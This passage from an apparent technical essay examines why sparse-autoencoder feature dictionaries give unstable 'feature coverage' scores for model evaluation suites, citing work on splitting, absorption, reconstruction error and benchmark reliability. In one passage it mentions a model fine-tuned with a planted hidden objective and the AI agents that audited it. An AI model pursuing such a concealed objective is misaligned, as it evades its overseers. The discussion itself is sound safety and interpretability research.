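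The unstable features matter for unlisted cues. Their labels mostly describe the surface of the text, such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. The word "substring" appears in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features. Exam layout is a cue of this type, so one dictionary may have a feature for part of it and another may have none. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable features hardly changed the model's predictions on average over ordinary text, but a feature with little effect there could still matter on the few prompts with an odd layout.

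These studies compared features but did not compare coverage scores. Two dictionaries with different features could still give a suite the same coverage percentage, much as two opinion polls can agree although they question different people. Changing the seed may therefore affect the list of features the suite misses more than it affects the percentage.

A dictionary's features also depend on how much data it was trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type of autoencoder reconstructed the activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched those from the 500-million-token run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a dictionary's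 features would stay the same with more training data.

### One feature becomes five

Size affects the percentage directly. Suppose a small dictionary has ten features and a suite activates eight of them. One of the other two responds to requests about fraud. A larger dictionary has the same features, except that it splits fraud into five: bank, insurance, tax, charity and online shopping. The suite hasn't changed, but its coverage falls from 80% to 57%. The table also shows what happens if the split affects a feature that the suite does cover:

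| Dictionary | Features | Active on at least one test | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Uncovered feature split into five | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Covered feature split, tests activate one part | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Covered feature split, tests activate all five parts | 14 | 12 | 86% |

Splitting one of 16,384 features into narrower ones would barely change a suite's coverage, but a much larger dictionary can split thousands. If a suite covers 90% of a dictionary's features, and each uncovered feature splits into five while the covered ones don't split, coverage drops to 90/140, or 64%. Narrow features are also active less often than broad ones, so a fixed suite's coverage will probably fall as the dictionary grows.

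A larger dictionary can add new features as well as splitting existing ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for GPT-2. In the larger one, 657 features (43%), including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so they held information that it had missed.

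Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, because a blue square then needs only one active feature instead of two. Three tests (a red circle, a blue square and a green triangle) would cover all six features in the small dictionary but only three of the nine in the larger one. The first score resembles coverage of single values and the second resembles pairwise coverage, though both are called "feature coverage".

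Real features show signs of the same merging. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a large dictionary, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts that included science, fame and Germany. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic units, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task. That advice is sensible for exploring a model, but it leaves a coverage score without a natural denominator.

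### Features that stay silent

Measuring coverage also assumes that a feature is active whenever its concept is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to words beginning with S. It was active on most of the S words they tried but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction.

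To check that the model used this component, they asked it for the word's first letter and switched features off one at a time. Switching off the "short" feature did by far the most damage. If they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature beforehand, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the "short" feature had absorbed the more general "starts with S" feature.

Absorption happens because training penalizes the autoencoder for having many features active at once. The word "short" always begins with S, so the autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by building the letter into the feature for the word. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that allow fewer active features.

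Absorption can create false gaps, because a suite may contain a concept without activating its main feature. It can also hide real gaps. In the exam example, counting on/off combinations exposed the gap because no test had harm without exam layout. Suppose the dictionary also has a chemistry-exam feature that has absorbed the layout. Harmful chemistry exams would then activate the harm feature but not the general layout feature, so the score would count "harm without layout" as covered even though the suite still has no harmful chats.

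### What the dictionary leaves out

A dictionary reconstructs only part of each activation, and its features cannot cover the rest. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this reconstruction error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72% across dictionaries. In the middle layers they examined most closely, enlarging the dictionary without changing the number of active features per token left the unpredictable part of the error about the same size. Larger and smaller dictionaries also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

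Both parts of the error affected the model's predictions in proportion to their size, so a tester cannot dismiss the missing part as mere noise. A tester could at least list the prompts with the largest reconstruction errors, since some of them may contain a cue that the dictionary lacks.

Rare concepts are probably the most likely to be missing from a feature dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, each with 3,200 features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, recovered 43%.

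Only 288 of the 3,200 true directions (9%) have a close counterpart in the dictionary. An evaluation suite could therefore activate every learned feature and score 100% while leaving most of the true directions untested. The artificial directions occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text, so these percentages may not carry over to language models. The experiment does show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary includes the true directions.

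### Labels for nearly random features

A tester who wants to fill a gap has to know what the missing feature means. In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model use each feature's label to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature (half of them did). The predictions were right 90% of the time for ordinary dictionaries.

A label with high accuracy can still be a poor guide to when a rare feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 ordinary prompts, and its label is right for 90% of the active prompts and 90% of the inactive ones. The label will fit 90 active prompts and 990 inactive ones, so only about 8% of the prompts that fit the label activate the feature.

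Korznikov and colleagues also asked whether good labels show that an autoencoder has learned anything. As a baseline, they gave each feature a random direction and let training move it only slightly, to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where it began. The baseline nearly matched ordinary dictionaries:

| Measure | Ordinary | Nearly random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
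| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Calling the baseline "nearly random" is a little unfair to the ordinary dictionaries. At a similarity of 0.8, up to 36% of a direction's squared length can come from training, and the baseline's encoder was free to learn. When the directions were completely fixed, the score for changing facts dropped to about 0.6. The benchmarks can therefore detect some kinds of randomness, but a good score is weak evidence that the features are the model's own.

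Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The labels could still score highly, but the share of stable features, those that reappear when a second dictionary is trained, fell sharply. Stability is therefore a better check than label scores, and training a second dictionary is a useful test of whether a feature should count in the denominator.

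### Testing the tests

If dictionaries disagree about a suite's coverage, benchmark scores may not reliably show which dictionary is best. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing dictionaries. One of them, spurious correlation removal, is an automated version of SHIFT and should be the most relevant to unlisted cues. On artificial data with known features, it gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. At some settings, better dictionaries tended to get worse scores.

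A second evaluation checks whether switching off the features for one class leaves other classes unaffected. When larger numbers of features were switched off, its score fell as training went on. Chanin advises against using either evaluation. These results do not invalidate the original SHIFT result, in which people chose the features, but they mean the automated version cannot rank dictionaries.

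The other evaluations had the milder problem of rarely distinguishing similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four similar variants of one type of autoencoder with three seeds each and calculated 34 scores. Only seven scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, and good reconstruction did not guarantee correct features in the artificial data. Even the most reliable evaluation of features, which tests how well a few of them can recognise concepts from 113 datasets, had trouble separating close variants. A tester who gets 80% with one dictionary and 57% with another therefore has no dependable way to decide which figure to believe.

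### When a simple probe does better

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared small classifiers (probes) built on features with probes trained directly on a model's activations, using 113 datasets. For each dataset, the researchers chose whichever method did best on a validation set. The feature-based probe was chosen for 14 of the 113, and having it as an option slightly lowered average performance on new data. Features did not help when training examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. They often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance in language.

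In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. The team made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data, so the correct answers are known. On its 4,096 most common features, linear probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The best autoencoders reached about 0.88.

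For a known list of harms, a tester would probably do better to train one probe for each harm and count how many probes the suite activates. Probes can also be unreliable. The classifiers that Wang and colleagues examined had partly learned the wording of harmful requests. A probe also needs labelled examples, so it can't be trained to detect a cue that nobody has named. A commenter on the LessWrong post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* argued that the negative results matter little to someone who only wants to discover features without labels, but still took them as a bad sign for practical uses.

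### Partial repairs

Some of these faults can be partly fixed. Stability, for example, depends heavily on the kind of autoencoder. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, only 0.3% of features were unstable in the classic design, which penalises the sum of all feature activations, against 10% in TopK. But the classic design had poorer reconstruction, explaining 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Longer training also reduced TopK's share of unstable features, but the share levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens.

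They also pooled features from runs with different random seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed activations almost as well. It would be a better denominator for common concepts, but it leaves out features that few runs find, which are often features for formatting and fragments of words. A tester who uses it for a steadier coverage percentage may therefore have fewer of the cues that a scenario grid also misses.

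The unstable features rarely came back individually, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. A coverage measure might therefore get around the problem by counting parts of that region instead of single features. Someone would then have to decide how to divide the region, as with the buckets used in surprise adequacy.

Newer designs have not solved the problem of rare features either. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, performed best in *SynthSAEBench*. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, they recovered somewhat more features of medium frequency than other types but missed some of the most common. More data did not reliably reduce absorption in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments. Every training method still requires choosing a dictionary size.

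### After fine-tuning, and across models

Developers often keep training a model after someone has built a dictionary for it. Suppose the dictionary has two features, harm with direction (1, 0, 0) and French with direction (0, 1, 0). Fine-tuning then teaches the model to react to exam layout along (0, 0, 1). A harmful exam question in English now gives the activation (1, 0, 1), which the old dictionary reconstructs as (1, 0, 0). The evaluation suite can still score 2 out of 2 for coverage, and the new reaction appears only in the reconstruction error.

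This may be one reason AI agents auditing the model with a planted objective failed when their autoencoder's training data lacked the invented documents. Fine-tuning can also give an old feature a new role, as with the Llama feature for scientific text that became active when the model acted on its hidden objective. In such a case, the reconstruction error might not rise, even though the old label would be misleading. A tester should at least compare the error on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, and write new labels from the fine-tuned model's activations.

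Comparing a suite's coverage across two models is even harder. If the suite scores 80% on one and 70% on the other, the second model's dictionary may be larger or may split concepts into more features. The tester would first have to match features between the two dictionaries. For a model and its fine-tuned version, the tester can compare feature directions using Paulo and Belrose's method. Unrelated models have different activation spaces, so the tester would have to match features by the texts that activate them.

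Suppose two models' dictionaries each have 1,000 features, and 300 of them match. If the suite activates 240 of the matched features in one model and 270 in the other, the scores of 80% and 90% are comparable. But these scores leave out the 700 unmatched features in each dictionary, where a cue that only one model reacts to is most likely to appear. The number of matches may also depend on whether the dictionaries were trained with the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google had used the same seed for every autoencoder in its first Gemma Scope collection, which may have helped other researchers match features between layers.

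### Gaps and percentages

These problems don't affect a gap that a tester can confirm in the prompts. MMLU has no question about the Cuban Missile Crisis, whichever dictionary was used to find that gap. Unstable features can even help, because a second dictionary trained with a new seed may reveal possible gaps that the first one missed. A tester who follows a false lead loses only the time spent checking it.

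Comparisons within one dictionary are also reasonable, as long as the model and the activation threshold stay the same. A tester can pick whichever of two prompts activates more new features, then judge that choice by the faults the prompt reveals. Feature splitting and absorption may distort the ranking, but they apply to both prompts.

A coverage percentage offered as assurance, such as "The suite covers 95% of the model's features", depends on the size of the dictionary, the threshold and the share of the activation that the dictionary explains, and a keyword search cannot confirm it. If a developer had to reach 80% before releasing a model, it might be able to pass just by choosing a smaller dictionary.
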